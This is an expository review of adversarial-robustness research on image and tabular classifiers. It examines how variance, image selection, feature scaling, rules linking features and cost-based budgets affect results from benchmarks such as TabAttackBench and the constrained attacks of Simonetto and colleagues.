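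Preprocessing can undo the benefit of the penalty. When Tanay and Griffin divided every pixel by its standard deviation before training, the test error fell to 1.2%, but the angle rose to 86 degrees and a few pixels at the edge of the image dominated the weights. Rescaling gave those low-variance pixels the same variance as the rest, so the classifier no longer needed large weights to use them. Anti-whitening, which changes the scale in the opposite direction, made the classifier more robust. Standardising inputs before training therefore changes which features the penalty discourages.

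Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks, like some SVMs, might be fragile because they overfit. Their evidence was that perturbations that fool overfitted SVMs look like fine, meaningless noise, as do those that fool image networks. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues later found real class information in perturbations of biomedical images, which is evidence that overfitting is not the whole explanation.

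### Are the lowest-variance directions the weakest in deep networks?

Measurements in Mouton's (2024) doctoral thesis, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, suggest that the low-variance argument doesn't carry over fully to deep networks. Mouton searched for the nearest decision boundary while allowing changes along only ten principal components at a time, starting with the ten of highest variance. The tests covered two families of convolutional networks, one of them trained on CIFAR-10. The argument predicts that margins keep shrinking as variance falls, but beyond about the thousandth component the average margin grew, and it was difficult to find any boundary within the valid pixel range.

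The directions of highest variance were not easy to attack either. When Mouton limited the search to the few components with the most variance, the images on the boundary had visible changes, such as altered colours or blacked-out areas. An unrestricted search found boundary images that looked identical to the originals. The directions most vulnerable to attack could therefore lie between the extremes of variance, but these margins do not establish that. A failed search does not prove that no boundary exists, and an attack can combine the effects of thousands of directions that each have little effect alone.

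Studies of image frequency are similarly mixed. In photographs, low-variance components mostly hold fine detail, or high frequencies. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues in which convolutional networks had smaller margins at low frequencies than at high ones. They also cite a study in which perturbations designed to work on many images at once consisted mainly of high frequencies. A network may learn to ignore the finest variation in its training images, as the SVMs ignored directions with no variation. The rule that lower variance means greater vulnerability is therefore well supported for linear classifiers but doubtful for convolutional networks.

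### Smoothing and saturating images

Ding and colleagues (2019) changed the distribution of pixel values while trying to keep the content of the images intact. They used smoothing, which blends neighbouring pixels and so produces more greys, and saturation, which pushes pixel values towards the ends of their range.

According to Xiong and colleagues, Ding and colleagues first proved that data spread evenly over a cube allow more robust classifiers than data spread evenly over a sphere. MNIST resembles the cube because its images are nearly black and white. Robustness fell gradually as smoothing moved MNIST towards the sphere, and rose as saturation moved CIFAR-10 towards the cube. Clean accuracy stayed the same in both cases.

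Part of the effect may come from variance. Pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation (σ) of 0.29, while values split equally between 0 and 1 have one of 0.5. Saturating evenly spread pixels until they are all 0 or 1 would therefore reduce a perturbation budget (ε) of 8/255 from 0.11σ to 0.06σ. But saturation also separates light pixels from dark ones, which makes thresholding more effective, as on MNIST. An experiment that changes both at once cannot show how much each contributes. Multiplying all pixel values by a constant would change the variance but not the shape of the distribution, so comparing this with saturation at the same ε/σ would isolate the effect of shape.

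### Choosing the images

Selecting test images can change robust accuracy as much as changing the classifier. In the earlier example of 100 images, a tester who kept only the 45 with margins above 4/255 would report robust accuracy of 100% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, instead of 45% and 15%.

Usually the tester doesn't know the margins and selects images by the result of an attack. Suppose FGSM at 8/255 fails on 300 of 1,000 images, and the tester keeps those 300. Accuracy under FGSM on the selected set is 100%, because FGSM produces the same perturbation each time. If PGD at the same budget fools the network on 240 of them, accuracy falls to 20%. On all 1,000 images it is 6%, provided that PGD also succeeds wherever FGSM did. The 100% accuracy under FGSM is therefore a result of how the images were chosen, and can't be used to predict accuracy under other attacks or for other networks.

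The choice of images can also make a network look less robust. Xiong and colleagues describe an attack that starts from images in sparse regions of the data, where the network has seen few similar examples. Even adversarially trained networks were not robust on these images. A fair comparison of two classifiers needs the same images for both, chosen without using the results of attacks on either.

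If only the training images are selected, the classifier can still be tested on an unselected set. Yang and colleagues removed the fewest training examples needed to leave the classes too far apart for an attacker to bridge within the budget. This helped classifiers such as nearest neighbours, which label an input according to the stored examples closest to it. Xiong and colleagues point out that the approach does not work for more complex classifiers, because removing training examples does not move the underlying classes further apart.

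### Variance inside the network

Some defences aim to change the variance of a network's internal features, the values its hidden layers compute. Xiong and colleagues describe several that add a term to the loss so that each class forms a compact cluster of features, far from the other clusters. This can improve robustness, but it differs from changing the variance of the inputs.

The budget ε limits changes to the pixels but sets no direct limit on changes to internal features. The scale of those features is also arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying one hidden layer's outputs by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 multiplies the variance of those outputs by 100, but leaves every prediction and the effect of any attack on the pixels unchanged. For this reason, Mouton notes that margins measured inside different networks need normalising before they can be compared, whereas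 margins measured on the input do not, because the networks share the same input space. Dividing ε by the standard deviation of an internal feature would therefore give a meaningless number. The relevant quantity is how far a change of ε in the pixels can move the internal features, relative to the distance between the classes in that feature space.

### Beyond images

Most of the papers Xiong and colleagues reviewed report experiments only on images, even when the property studied applies to any data. Bhagoji and colleagues are a partial exception because they also used motion recordings. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the optimal attack fooled an undefended SVM on 99.0% of MNIST digits but on 77.3% of the recordings. The datasets differ in the number and scale of their features and in how well the classes separate, and Bhagoji and colleagues did not test which difference caused the gap.

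A fixed ε may not have the same meaning outside images. Xiong and colleagues give the example of malware detectors whose features record only whether a program has some property. An attacker can add or remove the property but cannot change it by 0.03. An FGSM sweep over images and tables would therefore have to be limited to numeric features. It could test the role of variance only if the researchers also measured ε/σ and the distance between the class means for each feature.

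## Tabular benchmarks: one budget over unlike features

A table of loan applications can mix incomes, ages, counts and categories. An L-infinity budget gives every column the same ε, so how far an attacker can change a value depends on how researchers scaled its column. On one large benchmark, gradient-sign attacks mostly stopped becoming more effective at ε = 0.3, or 30% of a column's range, which is about ten times the usual image budget of 8/255. In some tests a larger budget did less damage, because the attack searched poorly or produced rows that could not exist.

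### What ε = 0.1 means in each column

Researchers often rescale each numerical column to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range. A budget of ε then allows a change of ε times the range in the original units. Here are two invented columns at ε = 0.1:

| Column | Range | Standard deviation (σ) | Change allowed | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 |
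| Age | 72 years | 15 years | 7.2 years | 0.48 |

An attacker could raise an applicant's income from 30,000 to 130,000, but could raise a 40-year-old's age to at most 47. Measured in standard deviations, the allowed change in income is five times the allowed change in age.

The range depends on the most extreme rows. Suppose incomes start at zero, the highest is 1,000,000 and the next highest is 400,000. Deleting the top row shrinks the range to 400,000, so the same ε then allows a change of 40,000, or about one standard deviation, even though the other applicants' incomes are the same as before.

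Dividing each column by its standard deviation instead makes ε = 0.1 equal to a change of 4,000 in income and 1.5 years in age. This puts the columns on one statistical scale, but, as in the Gaussian theory, it ignores how well each column separates the classes. It also ignores which values can occur. If the number of dependents runs from 0 to 5, one more dependent is a change of 0.2 on the 0–1 scale, so a budget of 0.1 allows no valid change to that column.

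Categories are even harder to handle. Most models need numbers, so researchers usually give each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others (one-hot encoding). If the columns stand for single, married and divorced, a single applicant is (1, 0, 0). FGSM at ε = 0.3 could turn this into (0.7, 0.3, 0), which doesn't correspond to any marital status. If the software then picks the largest entry, the category can change to any other once the budget exceeds 0.5, but never below that.

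An attacker cannot change some columns, such as a credit score that the lender looks up itself. Other columns depend on each other. An applicant with 10 accounts in total cannot have 12 open ones, so an attack that raises the number of open accounts above the total must raise the total as well. An L-infinity budget does not enforce either kind of constraint.

### Where success levels off

*TabAttackBench* ran FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W on eleven datasets. DeepFool and C&W search for small L2 perturbations. Eight of the datasets have only numerical columns, and three also have categorical columns. The targets were logistic regression, a plain neural network and two transformers built for tables, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. The benchmark scaled the numerical columns to 0–1 and tested budgets from 0 to 1.

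For each dataset and model, the benchmark recorded the budget at which an attack's success rate first levelled off. This table counts the 44 combinations:

| Attack | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5 | 9 | 23 | 3 | 4 |
| BIM | 5 | 10 | 22 | 6 | 1 |
| PGD | 5 | 7 | 18 | 9 | 5 |

The benchmark tested no budget between 0.1 and 0.3, so a plateau listed at 0.3 may have begun anywhere in that gap. The budget at which attacks levelled off depended more on the dataset than on the attack. On Higgs, a physics dataset with 28 numerical columns, all three attacks levelled off at 0.07 on every model. On Adult, a set of census records with many categories, they levelled off at budgets between 0.3 and 1.

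The benchmark's success rates count rows that the model already got wrong as successes. Logistic regression classified only 63.7% of Higgs rows correctly, so an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 36.3%. For FT-Transformer on BreastCancer, a set of tumour measurements, that rate would be 2.6%.

FGSM, BIM and PGD produced nearly identical curves on several numerical datasets, so one step was often enough. On jm1, a software-defect dataset, the attack success rate jumped from its starting level to nearly 100% at a particular budget. A linear model behaves this way when most rows have similar margins.

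PGD often needed a larger budget than FGSM, probably because of its settings. According to the benchmark's description, PGD takes ten steps of ε/10, so it can move a feature by at most ε from its random starting point. Against logistic regression, the most damaging change to a feature is always the full +ε or −ε, and PGD can't reach it if the random start moved the feature in the opposite direction. Averaged over random starts and ignoring clipping, PGD moves each feature 0.75ε in the damaging direction, so it shifts the score by three quarters as much as FGSM. Against logistic regression, PGD leveled off at a larger budget than FGSM on three of the eleven datasets and at a smaller budget on none.

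### When a larger budget lowered success

On five datasets, BIM's success rate against FT-Transformer rose with ε and then fell. On BreastCancer it dropped from about 35% to nearly zero at the largest budget, and on MiniBooNE, another physics dataset, it fell from 100% to about 40%.

The largest budget was 1, which is no limit at all on columns that run from 0 to 1. The true success rate at that budget is therefore 100% for any model that uses both classes, and the fall came from the attack. *TabAttackBench* confirmed this by cutting BIM's step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the number of steps to 20, after which success stayed high at every budget. (Its description of the set-up gives the original step as ε/10, so the two accounts of BIM do not quite agree.)

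A budget of 0.5 is already extreme, as it is for images. If all the columns are numerical and no other constraints apply, the attacker can make every row identical.

### How noticeable the changes are

A person can glance at an attacked photograph, but there is no equivalent test for a row of numbers. *TabAttackBench* uses four measures instead:

- Proximity is the L2 distance between the original row and the altered one.
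- Sparsity is the share of features that changed.
- Deviation is the share of altered rows that count as statistical outliers.
- Sensitivity adds up the changes after dividing each by its column's standard deviation.

Without clipping, the definitions imply that proximity and sensitivity grow in proportion to ε under FGSM. Sparsity stays the same because FGSM changes every feature with a nonzero gradient at any budget above zero.

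Deviation has a threshold. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change in standard deviations and allows for correlations between columns. If the income and age columns above are uncorrelated, FGSM at ε = 0.1 moves a row by √(2.5² + 0.48²), or 2.55. At the conventional 5% level, the limit for two columns is 2.45, so every fully moved row is an outlier. At ε = 0.09 the distance is 2.29, and none is. Income contributes almost the whole distance. (This follows the benchmark's formula, which measures from the original row. Its text describes a distance from the centre of the data.)

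Small changes to correlated features can be conspicuous. Suppose a tumour's radius and perimeter have a correlation of 0.99. Moving both up by 0.2 standard deviations gives a distance of 0.2. Moving one up and the other down by the same amount gives 2.8, which is beyond the limit, because real tumours almost never combine a larger radius with a smaller perimeter. FGSM chooses the direction of each feature's change from the gradient alone, so it can easily break this correlation.

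*TabAttackBench* states that it took all four measures at a common ε of 0.3 for the three gradient-sign attacks. Several of its PGD distances are too large for that:

| Dataset and model | Columns | Largest L2 distance possible at ε = 0.3 | Reported L2 distance | Budget where success levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phoneme, logistic regression | 5 | 0.67 | 1.27 | 1 |
| WineQuality-White, logistic regression | 11 | 0.99 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
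| BreastCancer, FT-Transformer | 30 | 1.64 | 2.11 | 1 |
| Adult, neural network | 105 | 3.07 | 4.42 | 1 |

The distances fit the budgets in the last column, so the benchmark probably measured each attack at its own plateau. Some differences between attacks may therefore come from their budgets. In attacks on FT-Transformer with BreastCancer data, PGD moved rows six times as far as BIM did (2.11 against 0.34), which the paper attributes to how PGD searches. But PGD's plateau was at ε = 1 and BIM's at 0.1, and that difference in budget is enough to explain the gap.

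On Higgs, a budget of 0.07 turned every attacked row into an outlier on most models. On phoneme, BIM with a budget of 0.3, about four times as large, did so for only 11% of rows against TabTransformer. A few extreme values could explain both the outliers and the early plateau on Higgs if they stretched the columns' ranges and left most rows bunched together, but the paper does not report the standard deviations needed to check this.

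*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) had found that FGSM and PGD often succeed but do poorly on deviation and sensitivity. It described an exhaustive search for the best budget on each dataset as impractical.

The benchmark's sensitivity scores are hard to use. A column that runs from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the printed formula should give a score of at least twice the L2 distance. On Higgs, the gradient-sign attacks moved rows by an L2 distance of 0.19 to 0.25, which implies scores of at least 0.38, yet no score exceeds 0.03. The published scores must have been scaled some other way.

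The paper's results on categorical features probably reflect how those features were encoded more than any bias in the attacks. FGSM and BIM changed at most 1% of the category columns in attacks on neural networks, and the paper concludes that both attacks are biased towards numerical features. But FGSM changes every feature that has a gradient, so the networks more likely passed no gradient back to those columns. Against logistic regression, the attacks changed 40% to 52% of the category columns, which is close to the half expected if clipping cancels any step that would take an entry of 0 or 1 out of range.

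*TabAttackBench* combines the four measures into one score with a harmonic mean, where a lower score means a less noticeable change. A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest value, so one low measure can make the score low even when the other three are high. An attack with normalised scores of 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.01 gets an average of 0.04, even though it changed every feature and made every row an outlier. The benchmark also concludes that DeepFool and FGSM are both effective, but that only DeepFool is hard to notice. This conclusion has a firmer basis than the score, because DeepFool stops soon after it crosses the decision boundary, whereas FGSM uses the whole budget on every row. Giving FGSM the smallest successful ε for each row would make the comparison fairer.

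### Attacks that obey the rules of the data

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) and *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested attacks that must produce rows that could actually occur. Both limit the L2 norm of the change, so their ε = 0.5 is a different budget from the 0.5 in *TabAttackBench*. If the columns run from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one column by half its range, or 63 columns by 0.063 each. Replacing one category with another in one-hot columns is a change with an L2 norm of 1.41, so it would need a much larger budget.

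The datasets differ in how tightly their rules bind the attacker:

| Dataset | Task | Features | Rules linking features |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | Detecting phishing addresses | 63 | 14 |
| LCLD | Credit scoring | 28 | 10, of which 7 are nonlinear |
| WiDS | Survival in intensive care | 186 | 30 |
| CTU | Detecting botnet traffic | 756 | 360 |

In CTU, the attacker can alter only 432 of the 756 features and cannot reduce the number of connections. In LCLD, 19 features are fixed because the lender controls them.

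The 2024 attack works in two stages. The first, CAPGD, follows the gradient of the loss minus a penalty for each broken rule. If the rule is that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts, the penalty is the excess, so a row with 12 open accounts and 10 total accounts has a penalty of 2. After every step, CAPGD recalculates any column defined by a formula on other columns. It runs once from the original row and once from a random point, and it halves its step size when the loss stops improving.

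If CAPGD fails on a row, the second stage, MOEVA, runs a genetic search that produces altered versions of the row over many generations. It favours versions that the model misclassifies, that stay close to the original and that break few rules. It needs only the model's output probabilities.

Both papers attack only the class that matters most to the defender, such as phishing addresses or botnet traffic, and they count an impossible row as a failed attack. Robust accuracy on one class can flatter a model, since a classifier that called every address phishing would score 100%. These are some of the 2024 results for networks with ordinary training:

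| Dataset and network | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, RLN | 36.5% | 10.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| URL, STG | 81.4% | 58.0% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| WiDS, TabTransformer | 61.9% | 45.9% | 22.6% | 2.6% |
| LCLD, STG | 59.5% | 53.6% | 38.5% | 48.9% |
| CTU, RLN | 95.2% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| CTU, TabNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

RLN learns a separate penalty for each weight, STG learns which features to ignore, and TabNet chooses features in several steps. Simonetto and colleagues report that a larger ε lowered robust accuracy in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and network. In two of the exceptions, RLN on LCLD and TabNet on CTU, robust accuracy was already zero at the smallest budget. In a third, STG on CTU, it stayed at 95.3% at every budget.

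Accuracy rose between ε = 1 and ε = 5 in five combinations, by as much as 10 points for STG on LCLD. The attack must therefore have missed changes at the larger budget that it found at the smaller one. CAPGD's first step is 2ε long, or 10 at ε = 5, on columns that probably run from 0 to 1, and the attack has only ten steps to recover.

### Larger changes break more rules

The 2023 paper also tested attackers who do not know the rules. On URL data, CAPGD with the rules cut RLN's accuracy to 51.8% at ε = 0.25 and to 20.8% at ε = 1. A version that ignored the rules left accuracy at 75.6% at ε = 0.25 and 88.8% at ε = 1, so quadrupling the budget made the attack weaker. The attack probably fooled the network more often at the larger budget, but more of its rows broke the rules and counted as failures. On LCLD, the version without the rules failed at every budget.

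On tabular benchmarks, robust accuracy can therefore rise with ε for a reason that doesn't apply to image benchmarks. To check for this, a tester can report how many altered rows fool the model at each budget and how many of those rows are possible.

The attack's implementation matters at least as much. For a TabTransformer on URL data at ε = 0.5, the 2023 paper reports 21.8% accuracy under an earlier gradient attack called CPGD, and the 2024 paper reports 91.9% under an attack of the same name. Only the 2023 formula rescales the gradient to length one before each step, so a small gradient would barely change the row in the 2024 version. Neither paper states whether this caused the difference.

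### Why the botnet curve stays flat

In the 2023 paper, RLN's accuracy under MOEVA alone fell from 0.372 at ε = 0.25 to 0.227 at ε = 1 on URL data, but only from 0.952 to 0.940 on CTU. CTU's 360 rules, compared with URL's 14, probably leave a botnet operator little room to use a larger budget.

A second experiment in the same paper points to the search instead. Simonetto and colleagues kept ε at 0.5 and gave MOEVA more generations and more offspring per generation:

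| Generations × offspring | RLN on URL | RLN on CTU | TabTransformer on CTU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 0.612 | 0.964 | 0.953 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.236 | 0.940 | 0.953 |
| 200 × 100 | 0.154 | 0.241 | 0.953 |
| 200 × 200 | 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.953 |

The first experiment used 100 generations of 100 offspring. With four times as much search, RLN's accuracy on CTU fell from 94% to 1% at the same ε. Nearly every row therefore had an attack within a budget of 0.5 that was both possible and successful, and the curve had been flat because MOEVA hadn't searched long enough.

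The rules and CTU's much larger number of features may still explain why the search takes so long. The rules alone do not make CTU safe, since TabNet fell to zero at ε = 0.25 under the same rules. A longer search does not always succeed either, as TabTransformer stayed at 0.953 in every run. Neither paper removed the CTU rules while keeping everything else the same, so the separate effects of the rules, the number of features and the network remain unknown.

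The URL figures also depended on the attack. At ε = 1, RLN had 22.7% accuracy under MOEVA, 11.5% under the 2023 combined attack, and 2.7% under the 2024 combined attack.

Adversarial training gave mixed results in the 2024 paper. Under the combined attack at ε = 0.5, it raised RLN's accuracy on LCLD from zero to 63.0%, and RLN's clean accuracy also improved slightly. TabNet's clean accuracy on the same data fell from 67.4% to zero. Since the test included only the critical class, TabNet had evidently stopped predicting that class. The training attacks ignored the rules linking the features, so training on rows that break these rules can still make a model more robust to attacks that follow them.

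### Budgets measured in cost

In 2022, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso proposed limiting attackers by the cost of their changes. *TabAttackBench* describes the method as replacing the norm with a cost function, converting continuous features to discrete values and searching for adversarial examples that an attacker could afford. According to the 2024 paper by Simonetto and colleagues, the method also considers the benefit of each change.

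Here are some invented prices for the owner of a phishing site:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Shorten the address | 0 |
| Obtain a security certificate | 10 |
| Buy an older domain name | 200 |
| Raise the site's search ranking | 1,000 |

A budget of 250 pays for the first three changes together but not for the fourth. Rescaling a column doesn't change these prices, and neither does one extreme row. Changes to categorical and numeric features are priced in the same unit, and a feature that the attacker cannot alter has an infinite price. The budget can also be based on what the attacker stands to gain. If the site will earn 150, its owner has no reason to buy the older domain, even if the purchase would fool the classifier.

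The drawback is that somebody has to set the prices, which differ between attackers and change over time. A budget of 250 for phishing cannot be compared with 250 for credit fraud, whereas an ε of 0.1 has a fixed mathematical definition, though it may mean little in practice. Wrong prices can also mislead a defender into leaving a feature unprotected because it looks expensive to change.

Search also suits feature costs that jump from one value to the next better than gradient steps do, but it can be slow. The 2024 paper tested BF*, a search attack from this line of work, under its own L2 budget of 0.5. On WiDS data, BF* took 10,472 seconds and left TabNet with 73.1% accuracy, while the combined attack took 25 seconds and left it with 5.3%. The test did not use costs, so it is evidence about the speed of one search method but provides little evidence about cost budgets.

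A cost budget does not guarantee that the original label stays correct, either. A loan applicant who pays off a debt has spent money and changed the row, but is also a better risk, so a classifier that now approves the loan may be right.
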